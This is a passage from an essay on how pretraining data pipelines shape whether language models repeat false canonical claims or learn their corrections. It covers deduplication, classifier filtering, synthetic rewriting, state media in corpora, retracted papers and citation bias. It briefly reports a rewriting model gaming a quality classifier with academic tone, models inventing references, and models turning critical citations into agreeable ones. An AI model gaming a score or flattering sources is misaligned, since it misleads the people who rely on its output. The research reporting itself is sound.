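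Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who worked on both TxT360 and the K2 model, explain in *LLM360 K2* why a duplicate count is hard to interpret. A page can have many copies because it is a standard legal notice, because people liked and reposted it, or because Common Crawl visited it many times. They store the number of duplicates so that users can restore the natural distribution of the web or choose their own weights. Nijkamp and colleagues go further by separately recording how many crawls contain a document and how many websites carry it. These two counts would distinguish a neighbourhood history page that stayed online for 15 years from a newspaper story that appeared on 15 sites in one day.

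None of this helps much with retellings. In the invented corpus, TxT360's weights would give the one surviving reprint five copies, so 305 documents would repeat the claim, still a share of 96.8%. The weights discount reprints steeply, but each of the 300 retellings still counts in full. If people had reposted half the retellings, but none of the corrections, often enough to get a weight of five, there would be 905 copies of the claim against ten corrections, a share of 98.9%. A widely reprinted correction would gain weight in the same way, but corrections seem less likely to be popular.

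### Several datasets, one page

Alrashed and Orabona extend the idea of using copies as a signal of quality. They combined web corpora that several research groups had published in the same language, searched for near-copies across them and recorded which corpora had contained each text. They then built a smaller corpus of documents found in at least two of the originals. They argue that each group's filters act as an independent "vote" on a document's quality.

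The experiments covered Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, using models with 1.46 billion parameters trained on about 29 billion tokens. In the table, 0 is the score for random guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Only documents found in two or more corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
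| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

The smaller corpus beat the best single corpus in every language, but most of the gain in Turkish and Hindi came from combining the corpora. Requiring agreement made a clear difference only in Arabic. The smaller corpus also held up better than the full mixture when the researchers removed documents that depended on the best single source, which is some further evidence for requiring agreement. In Turkish, the smaller corpus scored 0.203 after the removal, and the full mixture scored 0.191.

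The votes are also less independent than they must be for the argument to hold. The largest overlaps are between corpora derived from Common Crawl. In Arabic, the largest is between C4 and CulturaX, which share over 9 billion tokens. Alrashed and Orabona mention elsewhere in the paper that CulturaX merges the multilingual version of C4 with another corpus. Much of that agreement is therefore probably inherited from shared sources, the same problem that Dong and colleagues found among online bookshops.

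Even if corpora chose their pages independently, a page's presence in several of them would be little evidence that a canonical claim on it is true. Suppose five corpora contain the same retelling of the Genovese story. Five sets of filters have accepted it as readable prose in the right language, but the filters don't test whether the number of witnesses is right. If they are as likely to accept a well-written false story as a well-written true one, their decisions don't change the odds that the story is true. Truth and good writing may be slightly correlated on the web as a whole, but the five copies are still one writer's account.

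Requiring pages to appear in more than one corpus can also remove good text. In Arabic, the corpus with the most unusual content was also the best single source. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that agreement between corpora is sufficient evidence of quality but not necessary. For example, the rule would remove a careful correction on a small site if only one group's crawl had reached it.

### Filters that look for explanations

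Many developers now use a classifier, a small program trained on examples, to score each page. DataComp-LM trained its classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good examples: answers to instructions, mostly generated by language models, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. To make FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb team had a large language model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, with school teaching in mind. They then trained a classifier on those ratings and kept the pages that scored well.

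Both classifiers therefore give higher scores to explanatory text, such as textbook chapters and popular explanations, where canonical claims tend to appear. An archival review full of dates and witness statements may score lower, although a clear article titled "What really happened to Kitty Genovese" could score as well as a textbook.

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) provides some evidence of what the DataComp-LM classifier measures. Yu and Xiong trained a small language model to rewrite web pages and, in one version, rewarded it for raising the classifier's score. The model learned to write in an academic tone, which earned high scores whether or not the content had improved. They concluded that a score can be useful for choosing pages and still be a bad target for rewriting them.

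The classifier is useful enough for choosing pages that developers would be reluctant to give it up. In tests, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.286 when trained on the tenth of a web corpus that the classifier rated highest, 14% higher than the 0.250 for a random tenth. The score fell to 0.271 when the filter kept a fifth of the corpus.

A filter changes the claim's share only if it keeps different proportions of the documents that repeat the claim and the documents that correct it. If it kept 60% of the 301 documents that repeat the claim and 30% of the corrections, about 181 repetitions and three corrections would remain, and the claim's share would rise to 98.4%. If the percentages were reversed, the share would fall to 93.8%. These rates are invented, and the real ones probably differ from one claim to another.

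Nijkamp and colleagues also use quality scores to order the training data. Their models train on the full corpus early and only the highest-scoring text at the end, so that training reinforces good examples instead of overwriting them. Models forget more of what they learned early than of what they learned late, so this order could further favor whichever version of a story the classifiers score highest.

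### Extra copies of encyclopaedias and books

Developers can also repeat a whole source. In the training data for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues repeated Wikipedia six times, and patents, books and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange three times each, so that each kind of text would make a meaningful contribution. Without repetition, web text can far outweigh everything else. In TxT360, Wikipedia supplies about 36 billion tokens, while web text from Common Crawl supplies 4.8 trillion.

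There is a good case for weighting an encyclopaedia this way, because its editors ask for sources, argue about mistakes and revise old articles, which newspapers and textbooks rarely do for text already in circulation. Suppose one of the ten corrections in the deduplicated corpus is an encyclopaedia article. Including it six times gives 15 corrections against 301 repetitions, and the claim's share falls to 95.3%. If the article repeats the claim instead, the share stays at 96.8%, because five more copies add little to 301.

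Of the steps described so far, this one is the most likely to help a correction, because a minority gains far more from a few extra copies than a majority does. But it helps only if the encyclopaedia is right, and the same weighting also repeats books. If 50 of the retellings came from textbooks and appeared three times each, there would be 401 repetitions and 15 corrections, which would bring the repetitions' share back to 96.4%.

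### Retellings written by machines

Developers are running short of good text, so they now use language models to rewrite pages they already have. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training data prepared by the company DatologyAI, which generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web pages. The report's largest training mixture has 20 trillion tokens.

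The rewriting tends to produce the forms that teach facts best. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompts that turn a web page into something like a Wikipedia article or into questions and answers. It also describes synthetic textbooks. A model writes their chapters from an outline alone, so any facts in them must come from the outline or the model's training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used prompts for "structured pedagogical rephrasing" and produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

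If developers rewrote every page equally often, the shares would not change, but some developers choose which pages to rewrite. *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose methods DatologyAI built on, rewrites pages that a classifier has already rated highly. Suppose a classifier picks 100 of the retellings and two of the corrections, and a model rewrites each in five different ways. The corpus then has 801 repetitions of the claim and 20 corrections, so the claim's share returns to 97.6%, its level before deduplication. Another round of deduplication would keep most of the new documents because their wording differs.

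Yu and Xiong have done some of the most careful work on making these rewritings faithful. They trained a rewriting model by rewarding it for four things:

- a higher quality score from another model, which rates texts on criteria such as coherence and topic focus;
- a meaning close enough to the original's, according to a similarity measure based on embeddings;
- the same format, such as a list or plain paragraphs;
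- a length no more than 1.25 times the original's.

They then checked 30,000 rewritten pages against the originals. The rewritten pages supported 95% of the originals' key points and omitted up to 92% fewer points than pages from methods that only prompt a model to rewrite. Models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored 3.7% to 14.5% higher on 22 tests when trained on both original and rewritten text than when trained only on the original. The smallest models improved most. A 1-billion-parameter rewriting model needed 727 hours of processor time, compared with 63,360 for a method that prompts a 70-billion-parameter model, so the technique takes little enough computing to spread.

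A model that rewrites a text faithfully keeps its false claims and, like a writer who copies without checking, adds no evidence for them. A perfectly faithful rewriting of Gansberg's article still has 38 witnesses. Yu and Xiong suggest that large models which rewrite freely add facts from their own training. Such a model might correct a retelling of the Genovese story, but it might also put the 38 witnesses back into an article that had corrected it.

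Small losses could matter too. Three of the examples that Yu and Xiong print show what can happen to a page:

- A page about the model Kate Upton describes her as representing the September 2013 issue of *Elle*. The rewritten version puts her on the cover, which the original never mentions.
- A summary of a philosophy paper loses its DOI, the identifier that leads a reader to the publication, along with the site's menus. Its score from the DataComp-LM classifier rises from the 36th percentile to the 96th.
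- In an answer to an interview question about computer arithmetic, the candidate had written "i THINK". The rewritten version explains the same answer without any doubt, and its score rises from the 5th percentile to the 98th.

The answer about arithmetic is correct, and the rewritten page is easier to follow. But dropping an author's doubt also led to "may represent early changes" being treated as an established fact about muscle disease in the papers that Greenberg studied. Corrections rely heavily on words that express doubt, and on references. A measure of overall similarity is unlikely to change much if a long article loses one "probably", or even one "not".

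Rewriting could also strengthen corrections. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents a method that keeps updating its rewriting models during pretraining, so that they concentrate on material the main model has not yet learned. Its abstract reports that this was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the original text. Models often fail to learn rare corrections, so a method like this might give them more weight than one that starts from the best-rated pages, depending on how the method identifies what the model has yet to learn.

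### Benchmark scores and disputed claims

The evidence for all these steps consists mostly of benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of test questions. Yu and Xiong's 22 tests cover reading, common sense, problem solving and general knowledge. The FineWeb2 team chose 84 tests from 197 candidates in nine languages, and they state that their tests don't measure bias or diversity. Alrashed and Orabona used similar tests. These are reasonable ways to check whether a corpus produces a capable model, but none of the three sets was designed to test models on famous claims that later evidence has overturned.

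A model that had learned a correction could score lower on general-knowledge tests. On a psychology exam based on the textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined, for example, the expected answer would be 38 witnesses.

The way researchers choose tests may also hide the problem. The FineWeb2 team wanted tests on which scores rise steadily during training, because such tests give a clear signal from small models, and Alrashed and Orabona followed the same procedure. Scores on questions about false canonical claims might fall during training, since a model has to learn the false story before it can repeat it, so a test of such questions would probably not be selected.

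Nijkamp and colleagues reported scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Their larger model scored 48.6, third among four models of similar size, whose scores ranged from 45.2 to 56.4. Their smaller model scored 42.8, second of four. Both were trained on text chosen partly by how often it occurs, but the models they were compared with differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from these results how choosing text by frequency affected the scores.

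A better test would follow the FineWeb2 team, who trained pairs of models on data that differed in one processing step and compared their scores. Someone could do the same for rehydration, a classifier or machine rewriting, then ask both models in each pair about a few hundred claims with well-documented corrections. Most of the extra work would be writing the questions.

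## Evidence from real training data and deployed models

Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence about real claims comes from publicly searchable corpora and deployed models. The most informative studies combine the two, because a search shows only how often a text occurs and a model's answers show only what it learned.

### Counting a phrase in a corpus

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can count how often a phrase appears in it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses suffix arrays, as some deduplication software does, to find and count every occurrence of a phrase in a trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index to search internet-scale text collections.

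These counts can also predict text without any training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, describes the method. The software finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, counts how often each token follows it there, and uses those frequencies as probabilities. If that stretch is "a murder observed by", which occurs 20 times, and "38" comes next in 19 of them, the software gives "38" a probability of 95%.

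According to the same survey, OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, without splitting words or running past the end of a sentence. If a model recited Gansberg's opening sentence, OLMoTrace would list the reprints and any corrections that quote it.

Like deduplication, such searches miss retellings in different words. A search for "38 witnesses" would not find a page saying that thirty-eight people watched from their windows, but it would find one that calls the 38 witnesses a myth. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, since the model may have learned the story from other documents and produced the same words.

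*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how often names appear in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus with how well the models answer questions about them. The researchers searched the whole corpus for names and wrote multiple-choice questions about the most frequent ones and about those that occur exactly once. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of questions about material in the corpus and about 44% of questions about events after its release. The gap is probably exaggerated because the researchers had removed any question about later events that one of the models got right in a preliminary test.

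Their result for rare facts is more relevant to corrections. The models' internal states distinguished these facts with 84% accuracy, but their answers reached only 54%, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This fits what O'Neill and colleagues found with invented facts. A model that answers "38" may likewise have stored some of the correction.

### Scripted news in CulturaX

It is usually hard to tell which pages in a corpus derive from the same source. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines an unusually clear case. Earlier research had traced 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles to scripts that the government wrote and directed newspapers to publish. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought using officially approved content, and call the combined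 set state-coordinated media.

They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, which has about 189 million documents. They measured overlap with cosine similarity, which scores how many five-word runs two documents share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical documents. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match because the menus and advertisements around an article on a web page lower its score. People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying, from one document to the other or from a shared source.

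Over 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched about as often as the corpus overall.

These copies remained after CulturaX's creators deduplicated it. For two documents of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11. FineWeb's deduplication settings would catch about one such pair in three million.

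Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so web addresses would have revealed few of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media by web address in the FineWeb corpora and found that it made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two results may be compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The agreement could be partly luck, because the two teams used different corpora and lists of sites.

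Li and colleagues also measured how much duplication remains when developers deduplicate each crawl separately. They found 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, but only 58 million would have remained if the developers had removed copies across all the crawls.

### From the corpus to the answers

Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state-coordinated articles, and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the last ten. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and each completed at least as many state phrases as ordinary ones. The researchers estimated that the state phrases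 were also harder to predict, so stock wording alone doesn't explain the result.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. Each run used one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, or ordinary pages from CulturaX. The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, trained each copy to follow instructions in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from Llama 2 without the extra pretraining.

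After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The experiment by Waight and colleagues doesn't show how many scripted articles would change a commercial model. The 6,400 articles were the only text in that stage of training and the last Chinese text the model saw, while in a real corpus they would be scattered among billions of other pages. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that models retain recent text better and call the experiment a demonstration of a plausible mechanism.

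They then audited commercial models by asking the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing. When a language model judged the answers about China, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

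The last study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local language. The pattern held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways.

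The audits date from 2023 to early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since rerun three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. Every newer model still answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. The newer models completed far more of the state media phrases than the older models, but also more of the ordinary phrases.

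### What the state media study does not isolate

Waight and colleagues make a strong case that coordinated text affects what models say, but they don't show that repetition is responsible. Scripted articles have many copies, but they also praise the government, and censorship removes much of the text that would contradict them. No condition in the experiment varied only the number of copies. The comparison with unscripted news on similar topics comes closest to doing this, and the scripted articles had the larger effect. That could be because their wording is more uniform or because their slant is stronger.

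A cleaner experiment would train three models, one on a thousand retellings of a single script, another on one retelling and 999 unrelated articles, and a third on the thousand retellings plus some articles disputing them. Comparing the first two would show the effect of repetition, and the third would show how much dissent it takes to counter that effect.

Other causes may contribute to the audit results. Chinese text may be more favourable to China in general, and the ordinary CulturaX pages did make Llama 2's answers somewhat more favourable. Developers' choices in training after pretraining can also matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

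Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on models when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that public health bodies influence models in the same way, so coordinated repetition can also spread accurate information.

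A claim can face less dissent in a corpus without being repeated more often, because sources that dispute it can block web crawlers. In the English crawls that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the rise since late 2024 came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. The figures depend on how outlets are classified, and a 2022 classification gives a rise from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but the same could happen with other sources. If newspapers that print corrections block crawlers while sites that copy the old stories allow them, the uncorrected claim's share of a corpus will rise.

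Another difference is that Waight and colleagues measured how favorably a model's answers portray a government, rather than belief in a false story. Favorability depends on tone and emphasis, which a few thousand articles may shift more easily than they could shift a number such as 38.

### Retracted articles

Scholarly claims are a better test, particularly those in retracted articles, because the journal's decision is a clear answer to check against. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether the journal had retracted each one. The articles had all received a lot of attention on social media, and journals had retracted them before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data ran to at least mid-2024.

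OpenAI's GPT OSS identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). Together, the models identified 36 different retractions. All three identified the same 14, compared with about one expected by chance, so they had learned about some of the same retractions. In a separate test on 34,070 articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 0.11% of usable answers.

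Even when a model recognized that a paper had been retracted, its explanation was often wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 cited concerns about reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misreported where the materials came from and how the data had been processed, and others had questioned its measurements of electrical resistance.

Thelwall's results may understate what the models learned, because they come from a single prompt. The models often explained a "no" by pointing out that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have searched the prompt instead of using what they had learned. A chatbot with web search could look up the answer. Models can't identify which papers deserve retraction by reading them. When Thelwall asked about errors, Gemma 3 reported clear ones in at least 97% of the articles from each of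 eight journals.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models reproduce retracted findings, which is a separate question from whether they recognise the retractions. The researchers extracted 141 claims from 91 papers that were in Dolma, an open training corpus, and that journals had retracted after 2024. They then wrote questions, such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank items, whose expected answer was the retracted claim. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave that answer 88% of the time on one set of questions and 85% on a second set about the same claims. These scores are partly a result of the researchers using the same model to screen the questions. Llama 3, which was not used for screening, scored 85% and 76%.

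They also tried to make the models forget the claims, using further training that made the expected answers to one set of questions less likely while preserving other knowledge. The table shows how often OLMo 3 still gave the retracted claim after training with one of these methods.

| Further training | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.6% |
| To forget the answers to the first set | 44.6% | 78.5% |
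| To forget the answers to the second set | 54.9% | 44.1% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress particular wordings and leave the claim largely in place. The second row fits this well, while the third row fits less well because training on the second set also cut the first by a third. Another method removed both sets from Llama 3, but the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 65% to 51%. A claim is hard to remove once a model has learned it from varied texts.

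Neither study covers findings that failed to replicate, such as ego depletion, or that later trials contradicted, such as the benefits of vitamin E. These would be harder to test because a good answer describes a dispute, and there is no official notice to compare it with. When TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, came out in 2021, the largest models generally did worst on it. Its questions have been public for five years, so a high score from one of the strongest models of 2026 might only mean that it had trained on the answers.

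### Which papers models cite

Models can also repeat a finding by recommending the paper that reported it. In experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025), models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals when generating reference lists, according to *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), a study of gender bias in models' choice of references.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten commercially available models from seven developers. He asked them for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and checked the 69,557 references they gave against three databases. Between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's references failed the check. Those that passed had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields.

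This comparison makes the preference look larger than it is. Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and famous papers are a sensible answer to such requests. The medians also leave out every reference that failed the check, which tends to exclude obscure papers because models are more likely to get their details wrong.

Papers that researchers choose to cite are a fairer baseline than the median paper. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed citations from published papers on language processing and had six models fill them in. The papers that researchers had originally cited averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the citation. For the same purpose, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, where two of the models picked less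 cited papers than the researchers had. Models seem to favour famous papers more than researchers do, but by much less than a comparison with the median paper suggests.

Frequency in training may explain the remaining gap. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Only 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). It began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The model learned titles and first authors at the lowest citation counts, journals at higher counts, and years hardly at all.

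Niimi used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data. Citations also reflect how useful researchers find a paper, so these results can't separate the effect of frequency from that of usefulness. In Naser's data, between 77% and 92% of the verified references were free to read, against 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. This suggests that frequency matters, because free access makes a paper easier for a crawler to collect but is a weak sign of its value. The evidence is not conclusive, since open access varies by field and famous papers may be more likely to be free.

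Separating the explanations properly would require comparing papers that experts rate as equally useful but that appear in an open corpus at very different rates. Tools for counting these appearances already exist.

Naser also found that agreement between models is a good sign that a paper exists. Only 16.5% of titles named by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those named by at least three. He recommends this as a filter against invented references. Agreement doesn't show that a finding is correct, however, because models trained on much the same web pages are not independent sources. If three models all cited the 1998 ego depletion study, this would be good evidence that the study exists and was widely discussed, but not that its finding is correct.

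### How models describe the papers they cite

Liu and colleagues compared how published papers and a language model describe the work they cite. They took the 63,944 sentences with citations from 1,746 papers at three leading conferences in 2025. They removed each sentence and gave the model the sentences on either side, the section heading and the paper's title. The model had to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. A second model then labelled every original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

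In the human sentences, 21% of citations were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. All six models wrote fewer contrasting citations, and five wrote more supporting ones, with GPT-5.1 the highest at 41%. The last column of the table shows how often a model's replacement for a contrasting sentence was also contrasting.

| Writer | Contrasting citations | Contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting |
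|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

Models replaced between 12.5% and 31.1% of the contrasting sentences with supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supporting sentences with contrasting ones. Missing information can explain part of the lost contrast, since two sentences of a paper may not show that it found a problem with an earlier method. But missing information should lead to more neutral mentions, so it doesn't explain why support nearly doubled in some models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' general tendency to be agreeable plays a part. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

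The labels are only moderately reliable. The judging model agreed reasonably well with three human annotators, and a second judge found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' sentences, but both judges could be biased toward labeling machine-written prose as supportive. The "contrasting" label is also broad, since it includes citations that name a rival method the paper outperforms as well as those that dispute a finding. All the papers come from a single field, where such comparisons are routine.

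The models were less biased than people in one respect, self-citation. Human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, most often to support a point, and the models did so in fewer than 2%. In Greenberg's muscle-disease network, the laboratory that produced the supportive papers also cited its own work heavily, so a model might have cited more of the independent results, although their low citation counts would have made it less likely to choose them.

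### Model-written text as the next corpus

If researchers publish such sentences, later models will train on them. A rough calculation with the invented corpus suggests the possible size of the effect. Suppose models write another 410 documents about the Genovese case, and corrections are three-quarters as common in them as in the original 410. That is about the ratio of GPT-5.1's contrasting citations to the human ones. The 820 documents would then contain 17 or 18 corrections, and the claim's share would rise from 97.6% to 97.9%. If the models always gave the most likely version of the story, none of the new documents would be corrections, and the share would be 98.8%.

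A single round therefore changes the proportions only slightly, but each later generation of models would start from a slightly higher share and could lose some of the remaining corrections.

This loop is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not examine papers that researchers had written with a model's help. Authors may use a model only to polish sentences whose claims they chose themselves, or restore the criticism when they edit a draft. But some model output evidently reaches print without much checking. Niimi cites an investigation of the same three conferences in 2024 and 2025, which found nearly 300 accepted papers with at least one invented reference, and the number was rising quickly. The authors and reviewers had missed these references, and a sentence that praises a real paper the author would have criticised is much harder to catch.
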